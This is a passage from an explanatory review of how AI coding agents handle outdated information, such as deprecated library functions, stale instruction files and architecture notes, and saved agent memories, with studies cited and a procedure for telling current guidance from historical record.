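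Each model wrote a short program to demonstrate each update. The prompt contained either a brief notice of the change or the notice plus the function's full documentation. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether the program at least attempted to use the update, and the researchers ran the program with the exact library version that introduced it:

adoption rate = programs that attempt the update ÷ all programs

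executable rate = programs that run ÷ programs that attempt the update.

In a third condition, the prompt also included instructions to reason step by step and then check the generated code against a list of questions, such as whether the old function was gone and whether the code contained invented arguments.

| Prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Attempted and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 74.6% | 42.55% | 34% |
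| Notice and documentation | 92.9% | 66.36% | 58% |
| Notice, documentation, reasoning and self-check | 95.1% | 73.9% | 67% |

The first two columns of figures weight each type of update equally, while the last weights all 2,970 programs equally. The last column is the most useful because the executable rate leaves out every program that did not reflect the update.

Documentation made by far the largest difference. For deprecated and removed functions, it raised the adoption rate from 59% to 95%. These functions were also the easiest type of update, partly because many of the replacements existed before the cutoff, so the models may have known them.

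Ashik and colleagues report that reasoning and self-checking raised the executable rate by 11.33% in relative terms, or about 7.5 percentage points. Most of the gain came from self-checking. The models could only reread their code, but an agent can also run it, which should catch more of these errors.

The self-check still left 976 failures. In 195 of them the program did not attempt the update:

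- 42.1% ignored it completely
- 16.4% used only the old function
- 12.3% mixed old and new usage
- most of the rest used something irrelevant or invented.

The other 781 programs attempted the update but did not run. About a quarter (26.6%) passed the wrong arguments, and 16% relied on behavior the function doesn't have. But nearly half (47.9%) failed for reasons unrelated to the update, such as a syntax error. Of all the programs, about one in five failed because of the update.

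Modified functions were the hardest type, with an executable rate of 58% even with documentation. These functions keep their names and only a parameter changes, so a model can write the old call by mistake.

Models sometimes ignored an update and still wrote working code. When GPT-4o mini had to demonstrate NumPy's new function `numpy.unique_values`, it called the older `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. The study did not check whether programs that ran also gave correct results.

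All eleven models are old. The best performer, GPT-4o mini, has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, and most of the others are small open models. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a current agent would perform, but the error types are useful as a list of what to check for in its code.

### Renaming a library the models know

Mohammadi and colleagues tested newer models from seven families, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. One task was to move two web applications from version 1 to version 2 of Pydantic, a popular Python library for validating data. The models had no tools and could not see the repository, so they relied largely on memory. In 32 of 36 trials, their code passed the same 53 of 79 tests.

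The researchers then renamed the library and parts of its interface without changing its behaviour. For example, `pydantic` became `valirex` and `BaseModel` became `RexBase`. After the renaming, 66 of 70 trials passed the same 24 tests. The remaining tests mostly depended on the renamed parts of the library, where the models' memory of Pydantic no longer helped.

A further 52 trials varied how many of nineteen names changed, and recorded what the model wrote for each changed name:

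| Names changed | New name only | Old and new names mixed | Old name only, or an invented one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 8% | 62% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| 19 | 18% | 39% | 43% |

When five names were changed, the models invented none, so the 62% consists entirely of old names. With more changes, the models increasingly used both the old and new names for the same thing. Mixing them can be worse than consistently using the old version, because the code then matches neither version of the library. Much of the heavily renamed code failed as soon as Python tried to import it.

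Real upgrades seldom rename everything at once, and their new names are usually less arbitrary than `valirex`. The experiment is therefore a harsh test, but it shows that newer models can also revert to memorized names.

### Why models copy old snippets but resist new library names

These results seem to be the opposite of those for retrieved code. When Weng and colleagues gave two models an outdated snippet of a project's internal helper, the models nearly always copied it. Here, models given a correct notice about a library often wrote what they remembered instead.

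The most likely reason is that a model has little or no memory of an internal helper, so it has no remembered version to use instead of the snippet. Mohammadi and colleagues found the same with four libraries they invented. No model completed any of 154 migrations without the rules and source files in the prompt, but when these were included, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine of the twelve requirements.

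The general-knowledge questions that Bae and colleagues used also support this explanation. Models see the names of capitals far more often in training than the names of Olympic champions. When the prompt contained a false statement about a country's capital, the 8B Llama model repeated it in 0.5% of cases, compared with 77% when the false statement was about who had won an Olympic event.

The form of the information probably matters too. The model can copy a complete call from an old snippet, but a notice that a function was removed doesn't include a replacement, so the model still has to work out what to write. In the experiment with real updates, documentation with a signature and examples worked much better than a notice.

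Neither reason has had a clean test in code, because the studies differ in their models and tasks. A better experiment would make the same change to a well-known function and to an identical function with an unfamiliar name, and give the model the same documentation for both. If memory is the cause, the model should make more mistakes with the well-known function.

What a model learned in training can conflict with the context only on subjects the training covered. Training data usually includes NumPy but not a project's house conventions, so an agent that follows an instruction file on every convention may still write a NumPy call in an outdated form.

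### Version-specific benchmarks and newer models

Several benchmarks give a model a programming task and a library version, then check whether the code suits that version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) has 328 such problems for 26 Python libraries and scores the code with hidden tests. Most of the versions date from 2021 to 2023, so models have probably seen them, and the difficulty is to write code for the right one. Ashik and colleagues report that the best models solved 48% to 51% of the problems. They also report that models often failed to follow the stated version in two other benchmarks, VersiCode and LibEvolutionEval, and that retrieved documentation improved success on unfamiliar functions by up to 13.5% in the Rust benchmark RustEvo.

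The most recent study, *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026), tracked every public function in 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy and separated the stable ones from those that had been added, changed or dropped. It then tested models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on completing real calls, identifying functions from descriptions and recalling their signatures. The models had no tools or extended reasoning.

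Accuracy on stable functions hardly varied between library versions. Accuracy on changing functions fell towards the newest versions, and even GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on these than on stable functions. Most of the wrong answers were real functions from the same library, not invented ones. Some were correct for a different version, which the researchers call anachronistic.

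Two further findings bear on what a team should put in front of an agent. Adding the library's version number to the prompt made no measurable difference, while adding documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Both need some care:

- More than four in five of the functions in the completion task were stable. A version number could only help with the others, so an overall average might hide a modest benefit.
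- The documentation was a description of the function with its name removed. It told the model which function the developer wanted, which would help even if the library had never changed. The gain is therefore weak evidence that documentation corrects outdated memory.

Cipollone and colleagues defend testing models without tools. They argue that an agent looks up a function only if it suspects that its knowledge is incomplete, and it has no reason to suspect this if the old function still runs. This is a good argument about deprecated functions that still work, but it applies less to removed ones, because the code produces an error the first time it runs.

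Passing tests can hide many deprecated calls. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored solutions twice, once accepting deprecated functions and once rejecting them. One method, which gave the model a memory component, scored 74.39% when deprecated functions were accepted and 29.27 points lower when they were rejected. With retrieved documentation, the gap was only 3.66 points. This is limited evidence for documentation, because the percentages suggest a set of only 82 tasks, and a method that solves fewer tasks has less room for a gap.

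Commercial tools still generated calls to deprecated functions in 2026. In *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, da Mota (2026) had three app builders each create the same web application three times in May. SonarQube, a program that checks code without running it, found 204 uses of deprecated functions in the three applications from Lovable, over half of the problems it reported there. Deprecated functions did not make up such a large share of the problems in the other two tools' applications.

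da Mota attributes this to old patterns in the model's training data. But Lovable builds its applications from a template, which could itself contain deprecated calls or lead the model to write them. If it did, this would be another case of old code in the repository and not of old knowledge in the model.

None of these studies counted the deprecated calls in the work of a current coding agent that had an existing project, its installed libraries and permission to run the code. The rate for ordinary agent sessions is therefore unknown.

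### Version pins, documentation and the installed library

A version pin is a line in a project's configuration, such as `numpy==1.26.4` in `requirements.txt`, that fixes the version of a library. It keeps old calls working, since the functions they use can't disappear until somebody changes the pin. It also determines which form of a call is right for the project.

The results from Cipollone and colleagues suggest that an agent gains little from just seeing that line. The pin is more useful for finding the documentation for that exact version, since documentation that is newer or older than the version a project uses can mislead the agent.

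An alternative is to read the library's own code. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, built a tool called CrossCoder that does this in three steps:

1. It reads the project's configuration files to find the version of each library.
2. It obtains the source code of those versions and links the library's functions to the places in the project that use them.
3. When the model has to write a function, the tool supplies the relevant library code along with code from the project.

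An evaluation of CrossCoder used 316 tasks involving 13 libraries with breaking changes and ran each solution with older and newer library versions. It compared CrossCoder with prompts that contained no extra information, the library's name and version, or version-specific documentation. CrossCoder did better than documentation, and it also works for libraries whose documentation is missing or incomplete. However, it chooses what to retrieve by planning and following links between functions, so its advantage may not come only from using source code.

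A coding agent with a shell can do a simpler version of the same thing. With one or two commands, it can look up the installed version in the package manager and open the function's definition. The installed copy is the best reference because it is the code the program will run.

An automatic check is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent thinking to look. A static checker such as SonarQube can flag deprecated calls and list the old ones left in the repository after an upgrade. In Python, a team can also run its tests with deprecation warnings treated as errors, which makes many old calls fail visibly. The agent then gets a specific message like the one InsertPrompt supplied, and the warning often names the replacement.

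Researchers are also trying to change the model itself. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes an earlier method that edits a model to favour the replacement function, and proposes making the model unlearn the deprecated usage. Unlearning could help projects that keep their libraries current, but a project pinned to an old version may still need the deprecated function. For an agent that works on many projects, it seems safer to provide documentation or source code for the installed version.

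## Architecture notes and saved memories after a refactor

An agent can check a library call by opening the installed library. A specification or design note that explains how a project's parts work together is harder to check, because the explanation may draw on dozens of files. After a refactor (a restructuring of working code), such a document can be wrong even if every file and function it names still exists. The same is true of the notes that agents save for later sessions.

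Ghimire and Damian, who measured the accuracy of paths and dependency rules in instruction files, cite earlier research that found architecture documentation in open-source projects to be informal, rarely updated and often the responsibility of one person.

### A game with 26,000 lines of notes for agents

The most detailed account of outdated specifications comes from Vasilopoulos (2026), in *Codified Context*. Vasilopoulos, whose background is mainly in chemistry, built a multiplayer game of about 108,000 lines of C# in 70 days of part-time work. Claude Code wrote all of the code, over 283 sessions. The project soon outgrew a single instruction file and ended up with three layers of documents:

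- A "constitution" of about 660 lines, which loads in every session. It contains conventions, build commands and a table that assigns tasks to specialist agents.
- Descriptions of 19 specialist agents, about 9,300 lines in all. More than half of this text explains the project, and the rest tells the agents how to behave.
- 34 specifications, each covering one subsystem, which agents search when they need them. With the search program, this layer has about 16,250 lines.

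The documents were useful. Agents consulted the specification for saving games in 74 sessions, and Vasilopoulos reports no save-related bugs in that time. But the second and third layers overlap by design, so one refactor can make the same information wrong in both.

Outdated specifications were the main way the system failed. On at least two occasions, they led agents to write code that clashed with a recent refactor. Vasilopoulos describes one of them:

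1. A refactor replaced stored fields for characters' statistics with a system that computes them.
2. The combat specification still referred to the old fields.
3. An agent followed the specification and connected the damage calculation to the deprecated fields.
4. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. Vasilopoulos caught it in the same session but had to find the cause by hand.

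The count of two incidents in 283 sessions includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the actual rate may be higher. Vasilopoulos also spent one to two hours a week on upkeep, usually having the agent update the specification in the same session as the code. A team that does less upkeep would probably have more such incidents.

In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), a study of projects that write a specification before the code, developers also described specifications that went stale as the code changed. The tools in the study's sample addressed agents that depart from the specification while implementing it, but not specifications that go stale. Most users of these tools read the specifications only in part or left the review to agents, so a person may not notice an outdated passage.

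### Matching commits to documents

Vasilopoulos wrote a drift detector, a small Python program that runs at the start of each session:

1. It reads the recent Git commits to see which source files changed.
2. It looks up which subsystem each file belongs to, using the same map of subsystems and files as the search program.
3. If a subsystem's code changed and its specification did not, it adds a warning to the agent's context.

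The detector takes little compute and needs no language model, but it checks only which files changed, not what they contain. If someone corrected a typo in the combat specification while changing the combat code, the detector would give no warning. It would also miss a source file that nobody had added to the map.

False alarms are probably the bigger problem, since many code changes don't affect what the specification describes. Vasilopoulos does not report how many warnings were justified, but *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) illustrates how imprecise file-level checks can be. In its artificial projects, an update affected about 17 of 96 program behaviours, but a check that flagged every behaviour relying on a changed file would have flagged about 88. An agent that sees such warnings in most sessions may learn little from them, though a warning that names one specification still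 gives it a reason to compare that specification with the code.

### Weaker evidence than for commands and conventions

*Codified Context* describes one developer's experience with one project, not a controlled test, and Vasilopoulos makes no causal claims. Nobody reran the combat task with a corrected specification, so we can't rule out that the agent would have chosen the old fields anyway, for example by copying older code.

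The evidence on commands and conventions is much stronger because researchers kept the task fixed and changed only the text, as Mehtiyev and colleagues did with the stale test command. No published experiment appears to have done this with an architecture note.

Researchers could easily test how an outdated specification affects agents. They could take a recently refactored project and give agents the old specification, a corrected one or none. I expect the old one would do harm, because Vasilopoulos wrote the specifications as explicit instructions, with file paths and lists of what to do and avoid, and agents nearly always follow explicit written conventions. An explanatory design note with no instructions might have less influence.

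### Notes that agents save for themselves

The notes that agents save, usually called memories, can outlive the code they describe, and people may never read them.

An agent's records of its own work can go out of date within a single long task. *MemTrace* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) examined 9,226 records of edits, test results and diagnoses from 84 agent runs. For 57.0% of the records, at least one linked file changed later in the same task. Some of these records may still be correct, because the change may have been to an unrelated part of the file. But a record that the tests passed needs checking again if the tested code has changed.

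MemTrace, the researchers' system, makes such a check before it returns an old record to the agent. In Codex CLI, it raised the share of tasks solved on one benchmark from 35.4% to 56.6%. The gain may not come from the check, because MemTrace also tracks how records relate to each other and to the code, and the researchers did not test the system with only the check removed.

According to GitHub (2026), each memory Copilot stores contains a fact, the reason it matters and citations of specific lines of code. For example, a memory might record that three files must contain the same version number, and cite the line in each. A later agent is supposed to read the cited lines before it uses the memory, and to save a corrected version if they contradict it.

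GitHub tested whether agents would catch false memories by planting some that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. Agents caught the contradictions in every case, but GitHub doesn't say how many cases there were. The test was also easier than many refactors would be. If the cited line is unchanged and the relevant change is in another file, the citation will still appear to support the memory.

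In a comparison with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. This is good evidence that the feature helps overall, though it doesn't show how much the check contributes. The feature has been on by default for individual subscribers since March, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

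Copilot also deletes memories after 28 days unless an agent finds them useful and saves them again, according to GitHub's announcement of the public preview (2026). Age is a crude test of whether a memory is still correct. If memories went stale at the rate Ghimire and Damian found for paths, about 1% a month, nearly all the deleted memories would still be correct. But a memory that a refactor made wrong on its second day could remain for almost four weeks.

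Agents with saved notes read fewer files, which is one of the main benefits of notes but also gives agents fewer chances to discover that a note is wrong. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents with a note about the interfaces of their own earlier code opened 13.5 files per task, compared with 27.7 without it. The note also encouraged them to reuse that code, which may explain part of the difference.

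### A note that a check was done

Hsu and colleagues tested whether saved notes help an agent work out what a change has made obsolete. Each of their seven artificial projects was a TypeScript copy of a Python program that the agent could read but not run. In the agent's records, all 96 behaviours of the copy were confirmed to match the original. The researchers then supplied a new version of the original, with some values changed and a few withheld, and asked the agent to report which confirmations were no longer valid.

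One group of agents had prose notes listing what had been checked and where. Another had records with a fingerprint of the exact values behind each confirmation, so a program could detect any change. A third had no notes. The score, called F1, combines precision P (the share of flagged behaviours that really needed flagging) with recall R (the share of those needing it that the agent flagged):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

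| Median F1 over seven projects | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Records with fingerprints | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prose notes | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| No notes | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Haiku did no better with prose notes than with no notes, but it did better with fingerprinted records in all seven projects (p = 0.016). Sonnet hardly needed either, because it could use the copy as evidence of the original's old values. With one run per project and condition, the experiment could detect only large differences.

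Fingerprints may be less necessary in an ordinary repository, where agents can check the version history. The researchers removed that history because in an earlier round, 19 of 24 sessions had compared the new version with the previous commit, and all conditions scored about the same. Knowing what is obsolete also doesn't guarantee a good repair, since one Haiku session identified every affected behaviour and then broke the whole program.

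### Experience from earlier tasks

The studies above concern notes about code that later changed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, asked a broader question: does memory of earlier work in a repository help an agent with a new task? They built the benchmark from real project histories:

1. They took 555 programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, each based on a pull request.
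2. They looked for earlier pull requests in the same repository by following references in the discussion and tracing the history of the files involved. They removed any that gave away the solution.
3. A language model, checked by engineers, labelled each earlier pull request as strongly related, weakly related or unrelated to the new task.
4. They turned the earlier pull requests into 4,869 tasks that an agent could carry out and test.

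In the experiment, Claude Code, running the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, worked through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system saved notes. The agent then attempted the new task three times with those notes. The researchers compared five memory systems on 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory and 50 that it usually solved.

On the harder tasks, memory of related work raised the success rate from 35.3% to an average of 39.9%. Adding unrelated work to the memory reduced the rate to 38.8%. On the easier tasks, the rate was 94.0% without memory, 94.9% with memory of related work and 93.5% with memory of both related and unrelated work. These differences are too small to mean much.

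Chen and colleagues also report how often memory turned a failure into a success ("rescue") and the reverse ("harm"). If a task succeeds in k of three runs without memory and m of three with it, then for that task

rescue = (3 − k) × m / 9 and harm = k × (3 − m) / 9.

Average harm on the harder tasks was 7.1% with related history and 8.0% with the mixture. These figures include random variation between runs. If a task succeeds half the time with or without memory, its expected rescue and harm are both 25%. The difference between rescue and harm, which equals the change in the success rate, is a more reliable measure of memory's effect.

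Memory seldom helped the agent find the right files. It more often helped the agent decide where to edit within a file and what to write. These findings come from a comparison with the original fixes on 68 tasks that the agent had failed in all three runs without memory. Selecting tasks this way exaggerates the gains somewhat, since the agent would probably have solved a few on another attempt without memory.

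The researchers looked for failures that memory caused by reading the logs of failed runs on 76 tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory. In 115 cases, a memory had visibly shaped the mistake. Most often, the agent applied an earlier solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, even after finding the correct file. In other cases, the memory's assumptions didn't fit the new task, the agent changed more than necessary, or it kept using the remembered approach despite evidence against it.

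Agents commonly failed to check whether a memory still applied before reusing it. Reusing a memory made obsolete by a refactor would be the same fault, but the benchmark doesn't separate such memories from those that are accurate about an earlier task but wrong for the current one. Chen and colleagues could learn more about staleness by comparing memories of code that has since changed with memories of unchanged code.

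Other faults can make memory useless. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system did no better than the same model without memory. The main problem was the form of the notes, which often buried the useful lesson in pages of old transcript. In one case, a 334-line record reduced a model's successes from four out of four to none.

### When a new fact should replace an old one

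A store that never deletes anything will eventually contain several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) isolates this problem with 892 facts from Wikidata, such as which team a cyclist rides for. None of the data concern code, so the results are evidence about memory systems in general.

Statements enter the store in date order, and a question then asks for the current value without naming it. Old and new statements match the question about equally well, so a search by similarity has no reason to prefer the new one. Murshed compared several remedies on 468 facts. The last two columns show how often a small language model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered correctly from the top five results:

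| Method | Outdated version ranked first | Correct answers, no dates shown | Correct answers, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 53.0% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Keep everything, put the newer of the top two first | 4.9% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Overwrite the most similar old statement | 7.3% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Overwrite statements that name the same subject | 0.4% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

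Ranking the newer statement first made this model's answers worse, because the old statement was still in its context. A second model's answers improved slightly. Showing each statement's date solved most of the problem without deleting anything.

Overwriting works only if the system recognises that two statements are about the same fact. When later statements used a shortened name, the method in the last row returned the current version first in only 16.9% of cases, down from 97.2%.

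The main drawback of letting a system delete outdated facts is that it may also delete true ones. Murshed reimplemented ERASE, a published method in which a language model reviews the five stored facts most similar to each new one, and keeps, rewrites or deletes each of the five. With the larger of two models, search ranked the current version first for 95.3% of 150 facts. The smaller model also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement hadn't mentioned, and search results then contained no version, old or new, of 13.3% of the facts.

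A safer design keeps the old fact but marks it as invalid, so that a mistake can be reversed. Graphiti, an existing memory system, does this, but its default search ignores the marks. With that search, Graphiti ranked the current version first for 34.7% of facts. When Murshed changed the search to use the marks, the figure rose to 83.3%.

Unlike these facts, memories about code can be checked against the repository, which makes deleting them less necessary. But they also differ in that a refactor often leaves an old memory with no newer one to replace it, because nobody has saved a note about the change. None of the remedies in the table would help then, since each needs a newer statement in the store.

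When a developer reverts a commit, a memory based on it becomes wrong, even if it is the newest in the store. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, lists this as an open problem and calls for memory systems in which reverting a commit also reverts the memories derived from it.

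## How an agent can tell current guidance from historical record

When code and documentation disagree, either can be right. The documentation may be out of date, or it may state a goal that the code doesn't yet meet, like the rule against the component library MUI. To choose between them, an agent needs to know whether the documentation is describing the code or setting a goal for it.

### Four kinds of statement

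One way to sort statements is to ask what could show each of them wrong:

| Kind | Example | What could show it wrong | If the code differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/` | The repository | Follow the code |
| Rule for behaviour | Run the tests before you commit | Nothing in the code; only the team can withdraw it | Follow the rule |
| Aim | Do not import MUI; we are removing it | Signs that the team has given it up | Follow the aim in new code |
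| Record of a decision | In 2024 we chose MongoDB | As history, almost nothing; a later decision can end its force | Look for a later decision |

An agent can check a description of the code against the repository without knowing what the team wants. It can't check a rule for behaviour the same way, because a history full of untested commits shows that people broke the rule requiring tests, not that the team dropped it. When a document states an aim, such as a migration, the code will normally differ from it until the migration is finished. A record of a decision stays true however much the code changes, but an agent would be wrong to read it as an instruction.

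A rule that code always overrides documentation fails when the documentation states what the project is aiming for, and the opposite rule fails when the documentation describes what the code currently does. The precedence sentence that Xu and Wu tested favors the code, so it suits only projects whose code is current.

Xu and Wu also suggest training models to follow rules but to check descriptions, such as "We use print for progress messages", against the code. But the lines in their test projects were commands, so an agent can't tell rules from descriptions by grammar alone. Conventions are the hardest case because the same line may be a description, a rule or an aim.

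A single line can also combine current guidance with an outdated detail. In "Run `pytest tests/ifds` before finishing", the rule to run tests before finishing may still apply even if the path is wrong. In that case, the agent should keep the rule and replace the path.

Osmani (2026), in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, argues that language models don't separate what a team used to do from what it wants now. Osmani gives the example of an instruction file that mentions tRPC, a web services library the team now uses only in a few old endpoints. The mention steers new code towards tRPC. This is a practitioner's opinion, and no published experiment appears to have compared how agents respond to the same fact presented as history and as guidance.

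### Signs that a statement is current

Most signs of currency take an agent one or two commands to check, and all of them can mislead.

The simplest check is whether a path exists. Ghimire and Damian inspected 100 path claims that their program had matched to a file or folder, and 99 were correct. A missing path is weaker evidence, since only 42% of the missing paths they sampled from instruction files were real errors. For 27 of the 76 real errors, a file of the same name existed elsewhere in the repository, so a search by name would have found a possible match. An existing path can also mislead if a team has moved its work to a new folder and left the old one in place.

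An agent can check whether a documented command still works by running it, though for a test command it should read how many tests ran rather than rely on the exit code. A command that works can still be outdated, as when an old build script produces a package nobody uses any more. An agent shouldn't run a command that deploys software or alters a database just to check the documentation.

The best written source for library versions is usually the lock file, such as `package-lock.json` or `uv.lock`, where the package manager records the exact version it chose for every library. The lock file is misleading if the developer has not reinstalled the libraries since it changed, or if the project has switched package managers and kept the old lock file beside the new one. An agent can confirm which version is in use by checking the installed copy.

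The commit date of a line describing code is more useful when compared with the date the code last changed. If the code hasn't changed since the line was written, the line has probably not gone stale, although it may have been wrong from the start. If the code has changed since, the line may be stale, and the agent has reason to check it.

A recent edit is weak evidence that text is current. In *CCISOLVER*, Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025) examined 600 Java comments that developers had changed together with the method they describe. In 274 cases (45.7%), the old comment did not contradict the new code. Most of those edits added or removed detail, and others corrected a typo or changed the wording. These edits gave the comments new dates, but they are not evidence that the developers checked the rest of the text.

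A deprecation mark, such as Java's `@Deprecated`, is attached to the code, so an agent sees it when it opens the function. The lack of a mark is only weak evidence that the code is current, because teams often abandon internal helpers without marking them.

### Decision records and archive folders

An architecture decision record is a short document that describes one design decision, its context, its consequences and its status. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the status is proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded. *Lore* (2026) credits Nygard with popularising the format in 2011. Teams keep superseded records so that later readers can find out why the project once did things differently.

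A folder of these records therefore mixes guidance and history on purpose, and the status field is supposed to separate them. That doesn't work when somebody writes a new record and forgets to change the status of the old one. Both are then marked "accepted", and an agent that searches for "database" may open only the old one. The agent can check by searching the folder for the number of any record it opens, since a newer record often cites the one it replaces.

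The code can also depart from an accepted decision record without anyone writing a new one. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that when an agent notices this, it should add an amendment or a superseding record and never rewrite the original. Ghimire and Damian cite a study by Su and colleagues in which language models detected violations of decision records well when the decision was visible in the code. Detecting a violation doesn't show whether the code or the decision should change, so a person should approve the new record.

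Even when a decision's status is correct, an agent can misjudge its scope. *Record Sufficiency* points out that the format has no field for scope. An agent might take a decision that the team accepted for one service and apply it to the whole repository.

*Lore* proposes recording smaller decisions in commit messages, which keeps each reason attached to the version of the code it explains. According to *Lore*, this eliminates the problem of keeping separate files up to date. But a later commit can reverse a decision, and the old message will not mention it, so the agent still has to check whether a newer decision has replaced the one it found.

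Archive folders indicate a file's status by its location. The OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes keeps its plans in two folders, `active` and `completed`, so an agent can tell a plan's status from any search result that includes the path, but not from a snippet without it. Somebody has to move the file when the plan is completed, though. A completed plan also isn't necessarily obsolete, since it may be the best description of what the team built.

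### A decision procedure

Agents don't seem to make such checks often on their own. Gao and Chen found no case in 557 real sessions in which an agent explicitly used documentation to check code. Agents were also less likely to run a test within three steps of consulting documentation than at other times (odds ratio 0.39 after adjusting for the stage of the task, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.60). The logs record only agents' actions, so a comparison that an agent made in its reasoning would not appear in them.

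The following procedure combines the signs above. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Pick out the statements that the next action depends on, and split lines that contain more than one kind.
2. Check descriptions directly: open the path, run the command, look up the installed version. If one is wrong, find the current fact and use that.
3. For a decision record, look for later records on the same subject and follow the newest accepted one that covers the case.
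4. Follow a rule or convention if the code does not contradict it.
5. If the code does contradict it, look for a stated direction, such as "we are removing this" or "new code only", and follow that in new code.
6. If there is none, check the history to see whether the code followed the line when somebody wrote it.
   - If it did and a deliberate change later replaced the practice, the team has probably abandoned the convention. Follow the code.
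   - If it did and exceptions appeared one at a time, they are probably violations. Follow the line.
   - If it never did, the line is probably an aim. Follow it in new code.
7. If the answer is still unclear, ask the user. In an unattended run, choose the option that is easier to reverse.
8. Leave existing code alone unless the task requires a change. In the final reply, list each conflict and suggest a correction.

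Step 6 is based on Ghimire and Damian's finding that nearly all the violated dependency rules had been broken from the start. Nobody has counted this for conventions such as logging or error handling, which projects may abandon more often.

An aim can also lapse. The agent can compare the number of old uses today with the number when the line was written. If the number has fallen, somebody is probably still working on the migration. If it hasn't changed for a year, the agent should follow the aim but mention that the migration may have stalled.

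### The procedure in an invented repository

This example is an illustration, not evidence. Parcelbook is an imaginary Python web service for tracking parcels. Its AGENTS.md contains three lines that disagree with the code:

- "Before finishing, run `pytest tests/api`." The tests moved to `tests/http` in September.
- "If a lookup fails, return None." All 24 lookup functions raise an exception.
- "Make network calls with httpx, not requests." Of the 20 modules that make network calls, 18 use requests.

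Record 0004 in `docs/decisions` documents the decision to store parcels in MongoDB. Record 0011 documents the decision to use PostgreSQL for all parcels from 2025 onwards and leave older ones in MongoDB. Both have the status "accepted" because nobody updated record 0004.

A user asks the agent for an endpoint that gets a delivery estimate from a carrier and saves it with a new parcel. The agent needs all four pieces of guidance:

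1. The folder `tests/api` is missing. A search for one of the test files leads to `tests/http`, where pytest runs 61 tests. The rule to test before finishing still applies, with a new path.
2. Every lookup function contradicts the line about None. In the history, the functions did return None when somebody wrote the line, and a single commit in May converted all 24 to exceptions. The team abandoned the convention, so the new function raises an exception.
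3. Most modules contradict the line about httpx. In the history, all 20 used requests when the line was new, and two have changed since. This is an aim, so the new endpoint uses httpx and the agent leaves the other 18 modules alone.
4. A search for parcel storage returns record 0004. A second search, for "0004", finds record 0011. The estimate belongs to a new parcel and goes into PostgreSQL.

The second and third lines look alike. Each is a command without a reason, and nearly all the code breaks it. Only the history separates them. The two simple policies would have given these results:

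| Question | "Code wins" | "Documentation wins" | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the tests? | `tests/http` | `tests/api`, which runs no tests | `tests/http` |
| What happens if a lookup fails? | Exception | None | Exception |
| Which network library? | requests | httpx | httpx |
| Which database? | Unclear, since the code uses both | MongoDB, if the agent stops at record 0004 | PostgreSQL |

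In its final reply, the agent suggests correcting the test path, replacing the line about None and marking record 0004 as superseded. It could also suggest a better line about httpx. Ghimire and Damian recommend that such a line state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change, so Parcelbook's might read, "Use httpx in new code. We are replacing requests, and 18 modules still use it." The next agent could then stop at step 5.

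Real histories are messier because a team may combine a month of work into one commit with an uninformative message, or convert half of the functions and then stop. Some automated environments download only the latest commit, which makes step 6 impossible. The procedure also takes several extra commands, so it makes sense only for statements that affect the task.

### Automatic checks for maintainers

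Maintainers can catch many wrong descriptions before an agent sees them, usually in continuous integration (CI), the automatic checks that run on each proposed change. Treude and Baltes note that the search behind their DOCER study needs only standard Git commands and could run in CI. Because it raises many false alarms, it should warn developers, not block their changes. To fix an outdated name, Treude and Baltes propose having a language model search the repository's history for the new one. They leave open which kinds of outdated text affect agents' work, so the benefit to agents is unmeasured.

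Checking paths when they are written would also help, because many wrong paths were wrong from the start, and a check that only detects later deletions would miss them.

Dependency rules are harder to automate. Ghimire and Damian had a language model translate rules into a testable form. Of the 51 rules that then appeared to have been broken from the start, 15 had translations that didn't match the original sentence or left out a stated exception. A person needs to review each translation once, and then an ordinary program can enforce it. Such checks are one of the few remedies with a measured effect on agents, since ContextCov's checks raised compliance well above what prompts alone achieved.

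Finding a violation doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In an industrial study that Ghimire and Damian cite, fewer than half of the detected violations were gone four months later, and architects often changed the architectural model instead of the code.

### Tests written from the documentation

Checks on names and imports can't detect a comment that describes the wrong behaviour. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, address this by turning documentation into tests. One of their examples is `startsWithAny`, a function in a widely used Java library that checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. Its documentation claimed that capital letters made no difference, but they did. CASCADE handles such a case in four steps:

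1. A language model reads the documentation, lists the behaviour it promises and writes tests. One test expects "HELLO world!" to start with "hello".
2. The tool runs the tests on the existing code, and this one fails. Either the documentation is wrong about the code, or the model wrote a bad test.
3. To find out, the model writes a new version of the function from the documentation alone, and the tool runs the same tests on it.
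4. The tool reports an inconsistency if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, and no test does the reverse. A test that fails on both is probably a bad test.

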